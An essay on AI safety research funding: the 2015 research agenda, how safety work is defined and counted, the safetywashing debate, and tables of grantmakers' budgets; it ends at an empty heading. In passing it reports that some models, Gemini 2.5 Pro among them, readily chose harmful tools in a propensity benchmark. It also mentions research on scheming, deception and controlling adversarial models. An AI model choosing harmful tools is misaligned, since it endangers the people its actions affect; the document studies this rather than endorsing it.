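# Investment in AI safety research: economics, verification, security and validity, and whether the funding matches the risks

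## Where the research areas came from and what they cover

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems behave as intended or to reduce the harm they could do. Broadly, the term covers any problem of reliability or misuse, such as a chatbot that invents a legal citation or a car that misreads a road sign. A narrower sense covers only severe risks from advanced AI, up to human extinction. Companies, governments and charities fund both kinds of research, and they must judge whether the funding is in proportion to the risks.

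To judge whether the funding matches the risks, one has to decide which work counts as safety research, add up the money that goes to it, and find out what the money buys in each area. One then has to calculate how much spending the risks would justify and, if the actual sum falls short, choose where more should go. The research areas are explained first because a total means little to readers who don't know what work it pays for. An open letter and a companion paper set out these areas in 2015.

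### The open letter and its companion paper

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced on 11 January that leading researchers from universities and industry had signed a letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. The letter's central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Its web page, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), shows 11,251 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The letter didn't estimate the probability of disaster or name a sum of money, which may help explain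 how people with very different views of the danger could all sign it.

The detail is in the letter's companion paper of the same title, which *AI Magazine* printed in 2015. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides near-term research into economic impact, law and ethics, and computer science for robust AI.

The economic part concerns how to gain the most from AI while limiting harms such as unemployment and inequality. It includes forecasting which jobs will be automated and in what order, comparing policies such as education reform or a basic income, and finding better measures of welfare than GDP per head. The part on law and ethics covers liability, privacy, autonomous weapons and the trade-offs a machine may have to make between injury and material cost. Engineers cannot settle such matters alone. In one of the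 paper's examples, if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths rather than thanks for the lives saved.

### Verification, validity, security and control

Russell and colleagues split the computer science research into four areas, each covering a different way a system can go wrong. The table gives the question for each area. The right-hand column illustrates each failure with an imagined system that sets drug doses in a hospital.

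| Area | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | The specification forbids doses above a limit, and a bug lets the system exceed it. |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Every dose stays below the limit, but the limit is wrong for children. |
| Security | How can I prevent unauthorized access? | An outsider alters a patient's record, and the system sets a dangerous dose. |
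| Control | OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it? | Nurses notice the error and have no way to stop the pump. |

The question for security comes from a longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. The paper itself only defines security, as preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties". The definition is the better guide today because a person can manipulate a system without gaining any access that its owner had not granted. For example, anyone may type into a public chatbot, and a person could trick it into giving harmful instructions.

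Control, the fourth technical area, concerns human authority over a system that is already running.

The second half of the paper uses the same four headings for research on systems that might one day surpass people at most cognitive tasks. A funder therefore cannot tell from an area's name which kind of safety research a project serves. A grant for "verification" could pay for proofs about a car's braking software (safety research in the broad sense) or for work on systems that rewrite themselves (closer to the narrow sense).

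### How a verified system can still fail

To verify a system is to show, ideally by mathematical proof, that it meets a stated specification. Russell and colleagues give the general form of the resulting theorem:

*If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.*

Here φ (phi) describes the conditions in which the system will operate, and ψ (psi) describes what it must and must not do in them. For conventional software, φ is comparatively easy to write down because the programmer knows the machine the program will run on. A robot or a trading system operates in surroundings that its designers only partly know. If it also learns from experience, they do not know exactly how it will behave.

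Even if the theorem is correct, the system can still do harm in two ways. First, the assumption φ may be false. Suppose engineers prove that a robot vacuum cleaner will never fall down the stairs, assuming its sensors detect every edge. If the sensors cannot read a dark carpet, that assumption fails and the proof no longer offers any protection. Second, the system may satisfy the requirement ψ but produce a result people dislike, sometimes because conditions have changed and sometimes because ψ was a mistake from the start.

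Russell and colleagues illustrate the mistaken requirement with another vacuum cleaner, from Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig. The designers tell the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. The best way to meet the requirement is to collect the dirt, dump it on the floor and collect it again. In a room with 100 grams of dirt, a robot that collected the dirt ten times would score 1,000 grams, while one that cleaned the room once and stopped would score 100. A proof that the first robot maximises dirt collected would be sound, but the designers should have made the requirement about the cleanliness of the floor.

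Russell and colleagues explain that proving ψ itself is a good requirement cannot catch such errors, at least in any straightforward way. A proof needs a formal statement of what it is to establish, and nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" or "beneficial" against which to check ψ. They add that programmers who verify ordinary software often find a correct specification harder to write than correct code.

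Better proof techniques increase confidence that a system meets ψ, but they do not bring ψ closer to what people want, so a funder cannot make up for neglected work on validity by spending more on verification. Security overlaps with both. Verified software has fewer of the bugs that attackers exploit, but, as the paper notes, verification is only as strong as its assumptions. In the theorem's notation, an attacker looks for conditions in which φ is false, and a designer who has considered only accidents may have judged those conditions too unlikely to matter.

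### Why commercial use makes the areas more important

Russell and colleagues described a "virtuous cycle" in AI research in general. Once a technique leaves the laboratory and starts to earn money, even a small improvement in its performance is worth a lot, which attracts more investment in research. On its own, the cycle is mainly a reason to expect growth in capability research, which aims to make AI systems do more, or work faster or more cheaply.

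Commercial use also makes AI failures more harmful, and the case for safety research depends on this second effect. The Future of Life Institute's introductory page, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, compares a laptop crash, which is a nuisance, with a fault in a system that controls a car, a pacemaker or a power grid, which is far more serious. Russell and colleagues extend the point to the long term, when failures of validity could do more harm as systems become more powerful and autonomous. On this reasoning, preventing failures becomes more valuable as the use of AI grows. That doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for prevention, since a company can charge for a better product but may not bear the cost of harm to people who never bought it.

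Businesses' use of AI has risen. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In the round covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% had, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to the Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports a share of 3.7% for September 2023, but the Bureau then asked only about AI used in producing goods and services. In November 2025 it broadened the question to any business function, which accounts for part of the rise since 2023.

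Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The many small firms in the Census sample may explain some of the gap, but not all of it. Among American firms with at least 250 employees, the Census figure still averaged only 40.7% over the six rounds to 4 October 2026, as calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). The Bureau's two-week window probably also lowers its count. A high rate of adoption does not imply heavy use, either. Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The share of firms using AI is therefore only a rough guide to exposure to AI failures, which also depends on what the systems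 do, as one that controls a power grid may matter more than thousands that draft emails.

### The first grant programme

Within days of the letter, Elon Musk gave $10 million for a research programme that the Future of Life Institute would run. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge announced the gift on 15 January 2015 (CSER, 2015). *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Musk giving the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

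The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), repeated the paper's definitions of the four technical areas almost word for word. It offered about $6 million in a first round. The Institute expected to give roughly 50% to computer science, 20% to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics together, and 15% to education, but intended to let the quality of applications decide. That split would have meant about $3 million for all four technical areas and $900,000 for law, ethics and economics. Any project that made AI more robust or beneficial was eligible, which is the broad sense of safety research. Priority went to work that would stay useful if AI became far more capable than it was then, which favoured the narrow sense.

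Kumar reports that the Institute announced the 37 teams it had chosen on 1 July 2015. They were to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Another $4 million of the Musk-backed programme remained for later. Krakovna, a co-founder of the Institute, says in the slides *AI risk* that nearly 300 applicants had asked for a total of about $100 million. Roughly one in eight succeeded, and the grants covered about 7% of the money requested. Krakovna counts 32 project grants, one grant for a research centre and four for outreach.

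The projects covered most of the research areas in the paper. Alex Aiken's project was on verifying mathematical properties of AI systems, Michael Webb's on keeping the economic effects of AI beneficial, and Heather Roff's on human control of AI-driven weapons. Others were harder to classify. Thomas Dietterich's team studied how a learning system could detect that it was failing to handle a new situation. Krakovna's slides list this kind of anomaly detection under security, but it would be just as useful when there is no attacker and φ has stopped being true.

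The individual grants were small. Split evenly, the money would have given each team about $190,000 for up to three years of work. Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000, wrote in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that it was surprised how many projects cost only about $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected to pay for one graduate student.

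By then the Institute could report 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. These figures measure only activity. Open Philanthropy's programme officer thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine more looked promising enough that the organisation might have funded them itself. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in these ratings because it had not examined the projects in depth. It had also become more worried about proposals that address safety in name only, while the researchers continue work they would have done anyway. Funding such proposals can increase recorded spending on safety without producing more safety research.

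### The home insurance argument

Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible probability is enough to justify a modest investment in research on robust AI. They compared the investment to home insurance, which people buy because the chance of a fire is not negligible, even though their home will probably never burn down.

The probability in their paper is the chance that researchers will build AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. Unlike a fire, building such AI is not in itself a loss, so the comparison must also assume that these systems might do serious harm. The Future of Life Institute states the argument more directly, requiring only that the risks themselves be non-negligible. This version is hard to reject because even someone who thinks disaster very unlikely can accept it. Rejecting it would mean believing that the risk is practically zero or that research could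 do nothing to reduce it.

The argument justifies some spending but does not establish how much. For a house worth $400,000, a one in 1,000 chance of burning down each year means an expected loss of $400 a year, while a one in 20 chance means $20,000. Neither chance is negligible, so a household that knew only that its risk was not negligible could not tell which premium was reasonable. Describing the spending as "modest" does not help, because that assumes we already know how much is enough.

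Research also differs from insurance because it is supposed to make the harm less likely, as a smoke alarm or better wiring does, rather than pay out afterwards. Its value depends on how much it lowers the probability. An alarm that cut the annual chance of a fire from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 would save an expected $200 a year on the same house, and an alarm that did not work would save nothing, however great the danger. Any formal calculation of justified spending therefore needs the probability of harm, the size of the loss and the reduction in risk that a given sum would buy. Russell and colleagues give no figure for any of the three.

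## Deciding what counts as safety research, and counting papers and people

Before adding up the money, a funder needs a rule for which projects count as safety research, and researchers have not agreed on one. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, had to write its own definition before it could count safety papers. The definition, given in *How we define AI safety*, includes work to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. ETO deliberately made it broad enough to cover most of what other people mean by safety.

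Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, count only research on interpreting, aligning or securing highly capable systems to prevent misuse, loss of human control and catastrophe. They took this narrow definition from the safety frameworks and research agendas of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

### Four test cases

The table sorts four projects by these two definitions.

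| Project | Narrow sense | Broad sense |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that an AI flight controller keeps an aircraft within safe limits | No | Yes |
| A filter that stops malicious prompts from reaching a chatbot | Yes, if the chatbot is highly capable | Yes |
| A study of a model's hidden reasoning | Usually | Yes |
| A training method that makes a chatbot more helpful | Disputed | Disputed |

The flight controller falls outside the narrow sense of safety even though a crash could kill hundreds of people, because that sense depends on how capable the system is as well as on how much harm it could do. Silva and Oduro therefore class the reliability of specialised systems separately. Similarly, they count work on protecting a language model from malicious inputs as safety research, but the same work on a specialised image classifier as reliability research.

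Silva and Oduro classify research on hidden reasoning by its purpose. They count it as safety research if it gives general insight into how models reason, even if the model is a toy. AI ethics, in their scheme, covers explanations written for people whose loan applications a system has rejected. ETO's definition of safety research includes both.

Research that makes chatbots more helpful is the hardest to classify. ETO includes research on aligning AI with human intentions but excludes general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, and a method that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions may do both. Silva and Oduro have a category for "alignment training", which would include many such methods. The safetywashing debate, described below, is about whether they belong in that category.

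Even the broad definition leaves out some of the research areas in the 2015 agenda. ETO requires a direct link between a deployed system and the harm, so an article on how widespread AI might destabilise governments would not count. Most research on jobs and inequality would be excluded for the same reason. A funder who wants to count research on AI's economic effects has to add it separately.

The narrow definition also excludes most research on discrimination, and Silva and Oduro adopted it partly to criticise that exclusion. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found, 11% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mention race, and none name Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their rules cause some of this gap by classing most work on social bias as ethics. The rules don't explain all of it, because several papers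 found that toxicity filters and similar safety measures harm speakers of African American English, yet describe the problem in their abstracts as one of ethics.

### Safety's share of all AI articles

ETO applied its definition to English-language AI articles of every kind. Staff labelled a sample by hand, then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to predict the labels. They kept the rules whose positive results were right at least 74% of the time, used them to label a much larger set, and trained a classifier on that set. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes labels articles as safety research when they have nothing to do with safety.

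ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Annual output grew by 312% over the period, but the share stayed small because the rest of AI research was growing too.

Safety articles made up about 3% of AI research articles from 2019 to 2024, based on ETO's newest release. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. It counts 459,932 AI articles from China, or 25% of the world total, which implies about 1.8 million AI articles worldwide. Safety's share is higher in the United States (4.5% of American AI articles) than in China (1.5%), although ETO misses articles published only in Chinese.

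The increase from 2% to 3% may not be real. In the earlier release, about 13,500 articles (30% of 45,000) had American authors. The newer release has fewer such articles, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions better data on authors' affiliations and a revised classification of research fields. Changes like these probably explain the fall, and could also have changed the global share.

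### Safety's share of conference papers

AI researchers publish much of their most influential work at a small number of conferences. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten of them by title and abstract. The share of accepted papers on safety in the narrow sense rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025.

Another count, released in 2026, identified 2,328 safety papers among 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. The two counts agree closely, but they are not independent, because both cover these three conferences, use almost the same categories, and rely on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to sort papers.

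Much of the difference between the 8% share under the narrow definition and the 3% share under the broad one comes from the dates. ETO's 3% pools the six years from 2019 to 2024, most of them before the surge. Over the same years, 585 of the 31,566 papers at the three conferences counted as safety research under the narrow definition. That is 1.9%, which is below ETO's share, as one would expect from a narrower definition.

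The share also depends on which articles are counted. About a tenth of the AI research in ETO's database applies AI to medicine, and those articles seldom deal with the general-purpose models that the narrow definition is about. Papers at the three conferences deal with such models far more often, which raises the share.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted papers from many of the same conferences using a broad definition of safety that included robustness and verification. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and only 27% met the narrow definition. Most of the others fell under reliability or general machine learning. A funder could therefore cut the apparent size of the field by almost three quarters just by using the narrower definition.

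The sorting method can hide this effect. Roytburg and Miller's broad definition gave 2,874 purely safety papers out of 102,329, or 2.8%, while Silva and Oduro's narrow one gave 3.1%. Roytburg and Miller considered only papers that contained one of their keywords, set aside those that mixed safety and ethics terms, and did not yet have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML. Silva and Oduro's labels are uncertain too. When they repeated the labeling with a second model, the two sets of labels matched for 98% of papers in the first screening. They matched for only 85% on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of the paper, and much of that agreement could have arisen by chance.

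### What the conference papers are about

In the count for the three conferences, the largest subfields since 2019 are:

| Subfield | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
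| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that outperform their supervisors) | 164 | 7% |

Research on the most severe risks is much rarer. The same count includes 55 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, nine on controlling models that may be working against their developers, and three on biological risk. Together they make up 4% of the safety papers. Silva and Oduro found 28 papers on these four subjects, or 1.3% of their total. Even the narrow total therefore consists mostly of research that could help with severe risks but doesn't study them directly.

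Counting conference papers understates this work, however, because safety researchers publish many of their results as preprints, company reports, workshop papers and blog posts, which neither count includes. Each paper also has only one main subfield, so an interpretability paper about deception may appear only under interpretability.

Most of the growth has come from outside specialist safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text had such a link, or 16%. The true share is somewhat higher because the search covered a fixed list of organisations and missed some links. Even so, a total based only on grants from specialist funders would leave out the funding for many of these papers.

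### What the companies publish

An analysis in January 2026 tried to estimate what share of research at three frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, was about safety. It used a language model to sort the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index into safety, capability and other work. The share of safety work had fallen clearly at Anthropic since 2021, but had risen at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. By the end of the period, the three companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did.

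These results are weak evidence of how much effort each company puts into safety. A blog post is not the same unit as a research paper, and a title may not reveal what the work is for. The analysis also missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, so Anthropic's decline may be partly an error. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with language models, which makes its safety share look small. All three companies keep most of the research that improves their best models secret, which makes safety look like a larger share of their work than it is. Nobody outside the companies can tell how far these errors cancel out.

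ETO's figures give a rough comparison for some other companies. From 2019 to 2024, about 7% of AI articles with authors at Microsoft or Meta were about safety in the broad sense, as were 9% of those with authors at IBM. These shares are well above the 3% for AI research as a whole, but the same caution about secrecy applies.

### Counting the researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical safety research in September 2025, and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The comparable estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The analysis counts full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. The technical list includes 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. If the technical total kept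 growing at the 21% a year that the analysis found, it would reach nearly 800 by December 2026.

The analysis used an AI search tool to help find organisations and estimated their staff from their websites. This led to both overcounts and undercounts. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 people, but a researcher there commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI.

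The more serious objection is that the list covers only people at organisations known for safety. Another commenter, who works on technical safety at a university, pointed out that many academics do such research without using the label, and the author agreed. The conference papers support this. Silva and Oduro found 1,282 safety papers in the narrow sense for 2025 alone, which is a lot for about 600 people, many of whom do not publish at conferences.

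Counting authors gives a far higher number. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people whose papers in their collection were all about safety, in the broad sense. Only 1,233 of them had written more than one such paper in almost six years. The rest may have spent a few months on the subject, so the number of authors is a poor measure of how much work they did.

Estimates for the companies also vary with the definition. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column published in March, suggested that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Reported figures range from two or three people at xAI to about 200 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is more than ten times the one in the field growth analysis. Growth over six months cannot explain that difference, but a broader definition of a "safety" job could, for instance if it includes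 people who moderate content or write usage policies. Dividing a budget by a number of staff gives a meaningful result only if both use the same definition.

### Does some safety research only measure capability?

All these counts rely to some degree on researchers' own descriptions of their work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safetywashing* that such descriptions can mislead by presenting an improvement in capability as an advance in safety, which they call "safetywashing". A larger model may score better on a safety test simply because it is better at tests in general, and its developer can then advertise the result as progress on safety.

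To see how often this could happen, they compared safety benchmarks (standard tests that give each model a score) with a measure of general capability. They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the benchmarks on the same scale and then looked for the weighted combination of them on which the models differed most, which statisticians call the first principal component. Each model's capability score is its total under those weights:

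*cᵢ = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂*

Here *Bᵢⱼ* is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, and *wⱼ* is that benchmark's weight. The resulting single score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer result. The table shows some of the results.

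| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | It refuses harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31% |
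| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 68%, so a safety benchmark with an 80% correlation with capabilities ranked models much as another capability benchmark would. Around half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations with capabilities. On those with negative correlations, more capable models did worse, so research on these problems is less likely to become unnecessary as models improve.

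Sometimes the scoring method is at fault. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better, but the score adds a penalty for uncertainty to the calibration error. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 96% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20% for a measure of calibration error alone.

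Ren and colleagues gave three reasons why capability work gets labeled as safety research. People tend to assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and applicants want grants. Open Philanthropy had already expressed concern about grant applicants whose proposals address safety in name only.

### Replies and later evidence

Critics replied that the correlations reflect how past models were developed more than they reflect the benchmarks themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable and have usually had more safety training, so their safety scores could rise with capability even if capability did nothing to improve them. Ren and colleagues accepted that the correlations do not prove cause and could change with other models, but still considered them a practical way to ask which safety problems will remain as models improve.

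Truthfulness is still important despite a high correlation, though the correlation does suggest that developers may improve it anyway for commercial reasons. The failure of half the benchmarks also does not justify halving the number of safety papers, because the study tested benchmarks rather than research projects. It left out interpretability, the largest subfield in both conference counts, because that subfield had no well-established benchmarks.

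Later studies support the view that a model can be more capable without being safer. *PropensityBench (2025)* tested how readily models choose to use harmful tools. Safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was also among the models most likely to use the harmful tools. *PropensityBench* treats LMArena ratings as a measure of capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had examined them as a measure of alignment.

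However, a benchmark can have a low correlation with capability and still measure safety poorly. *Safety, or Just Capability? (2026)* examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. On one of them, R-Judge, a program that labelled every case "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. The score gives more weight to finding unsafe cases than to avoiding false alarms, so a program that cannot tell safe from unsafe can still do well.

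The study also shows how fragile such correlations are. Among seven models, those that did better on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, another safety benchmark (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the relationship vanished (+0.02). Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently, so a developer could look safe or unsafe depending on which one it reported. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, however, warn in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a project of the AI Security Institute, that safety benchmarks often duplicate one another, so good results on several of them may amount to little more than one good result.

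Safety research can also depend on progress in capabilities. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* rated safety papers by how much they had needed capable models. The share that depended on frontier models was 6.5% in 2023 and 1.9% in 2025, although it was higher among the most cited papers. Better models often made the experiments more realistic, but most papers could have been written without the newest ones. Using a capable model in an experiment is not a reason to classify the work as capability research.

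This debate suggests a test that a funder could apply to the helpful chatbot project in the first table before counting it as safety research. The researchers would measure the same model before and after the new training. If the model flattered users less or resisted more attacks while its general capability stayed about the same, the project would have a good claim to be safety research. If the only improvement was that people liked its answers more, the project would belong with capability research, regardless of the grant's title.

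## Adding up grants, public budgets and private investment

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes giving where it does the most good, estimated that spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective altruism movement alone spent $40 million in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that between $10 million and $50 million went to reducing risks from AI in 2020. The methods differ too much to show exact growth, but each of these amounts was small enough for one rich donor to cover.

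A single grantmaker now gives far more than that. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety research, security and building up the field. The organisation expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving and most other large donors focus on severe risks, so their money mainly pays for safety work in the narrow sense. This money is separate from the AI companies' own budgets, which need a separate estimate.

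### The main funders

Manifund, a website where donors can pay for projects directly, keeps a list of the main funders. The table gives the amounts, in millions of dollars, from the 1 November edition of its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many are estimates.

| Funder | Where the money comes from and what it supports | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna; research, policy and training | 409 | 1,000 |
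| OpenAI Foundation | A non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI; biological and cyber defence, model safety, AI's effects on young people | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises, and its own funds | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit; misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors; safety work in Europe and Asia | – | 100 |
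| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 Moskovitz; mostly existential risk from AI | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller funds; a shared grant round that began in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors; urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt; academic research | 10 | 20 |
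| BlueDot Impact | A training charity; small, fast grants to individuals and new projects | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | The German investor Jan Beckers; individuals and young organisations | – | 10 |
| Manifund | Donors and the people they trust to choose projects | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund; early-stage projects | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

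If the forecasts hold, the total will more than triple in a year. The 2025 figure is probably a little low, because Manifund leaves out some smaller sources, such as the Future of Life Institute, which gave $7 million that year. Manifund also has no 2025 amount for Astralis, which raised and distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

The largest number for 2025 depends on what is counted. Manifund got $409 million by adding Coefficient Giving's AI fund ($324 million) to its fund for global catastrophic risks in general ($85 million). Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million covers its technical, security and field-building work. Neither figure is wrong, but taking 2024 from one source and 2025 from the other would give an incorrect growth rate.

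Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants. When *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, it contained $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from more than 700 funders since 2003, and by November the total had reached $3.5 billion. Trace is useful for looking up who funded whom, but it can't serve as an independent check on the table. Manifund says that AI assigned most of the labels for cause areas and that its staff guessed the totals of funders that don't report their giving. Trace's 2026 estimate for the Tactical Opportunities Fund is $25 million, while the bulletin's figure is $40 million.

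### Money that appears twice

Some funders pass on money they received from other funders in the table. Coefficient Giving, for example, awarded BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 for three years of general support, and BlueDot then made grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund sent $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons.

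This overlap is small. If every dollar from BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund also appeared in another row, the double counting would add $68 million to the 2026 total, or less than 4%. The true overlap must be smaller, because some of that money came from donors who appear in no other row.

Combining lists of different kinds can cause much larger errors. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had obtained more than $30 million of commitments in 2025. Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. Most of the sum may therefore already be in the table, and adding grantees' announcements to those of funders would count it twice.

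Public programmes can include private money. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) set aside $20 million for safety research in 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

### Forecasts, commitments and spending

The amounts for 2026 are forecasts, and some have already changed a lot. In July the estimate for Longview was $350 million, extrapolated from the first half of the year. The current estimate of $200 million is based on a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. SFF had expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million.

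The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is less certain than either of those figures. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but Manifund had found no published list of recipients by November. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit on all its giving, which also covers animal welfare and democracy.

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion figure is better supported, but public records account for only about half of it. Its grants database showed $287 million for the two relevant funds in 2026. The database did not include three announced awards: $160 million to the research organisation Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a mathematicians' institute. Adding these brings the total to about $527 million.

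A commitment also differs from a year's spending. Redwood's grant covers two years, and the research group Epoch AI will receive its latest $68 million over three, or about $23 million a year. Counting such grants in full in the year they are awarded makes the annual totals fluctuate. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant of $11 million to a research centre at Berkeley, for example, would all count towards that year, although it was for five years of work.

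To compare funding with a year's risk, one needs an estimate of what grantees can spend in that year. A simple assumption is that they spend each grant evenly over two years:

*spending in 2026 = ½ × (awards in 2025) + ½ × (awards in 2026)*

For Coefficient Giving this comes to half of $409 million plus half of $1 billion, or about $705 million. Even that may be too high, since a grantee who received money in August is unlikely to have spent half of it by December. When funding is growing this fast, a year's commitments are much larger than that year's spending on research.

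### Grants for work other than research

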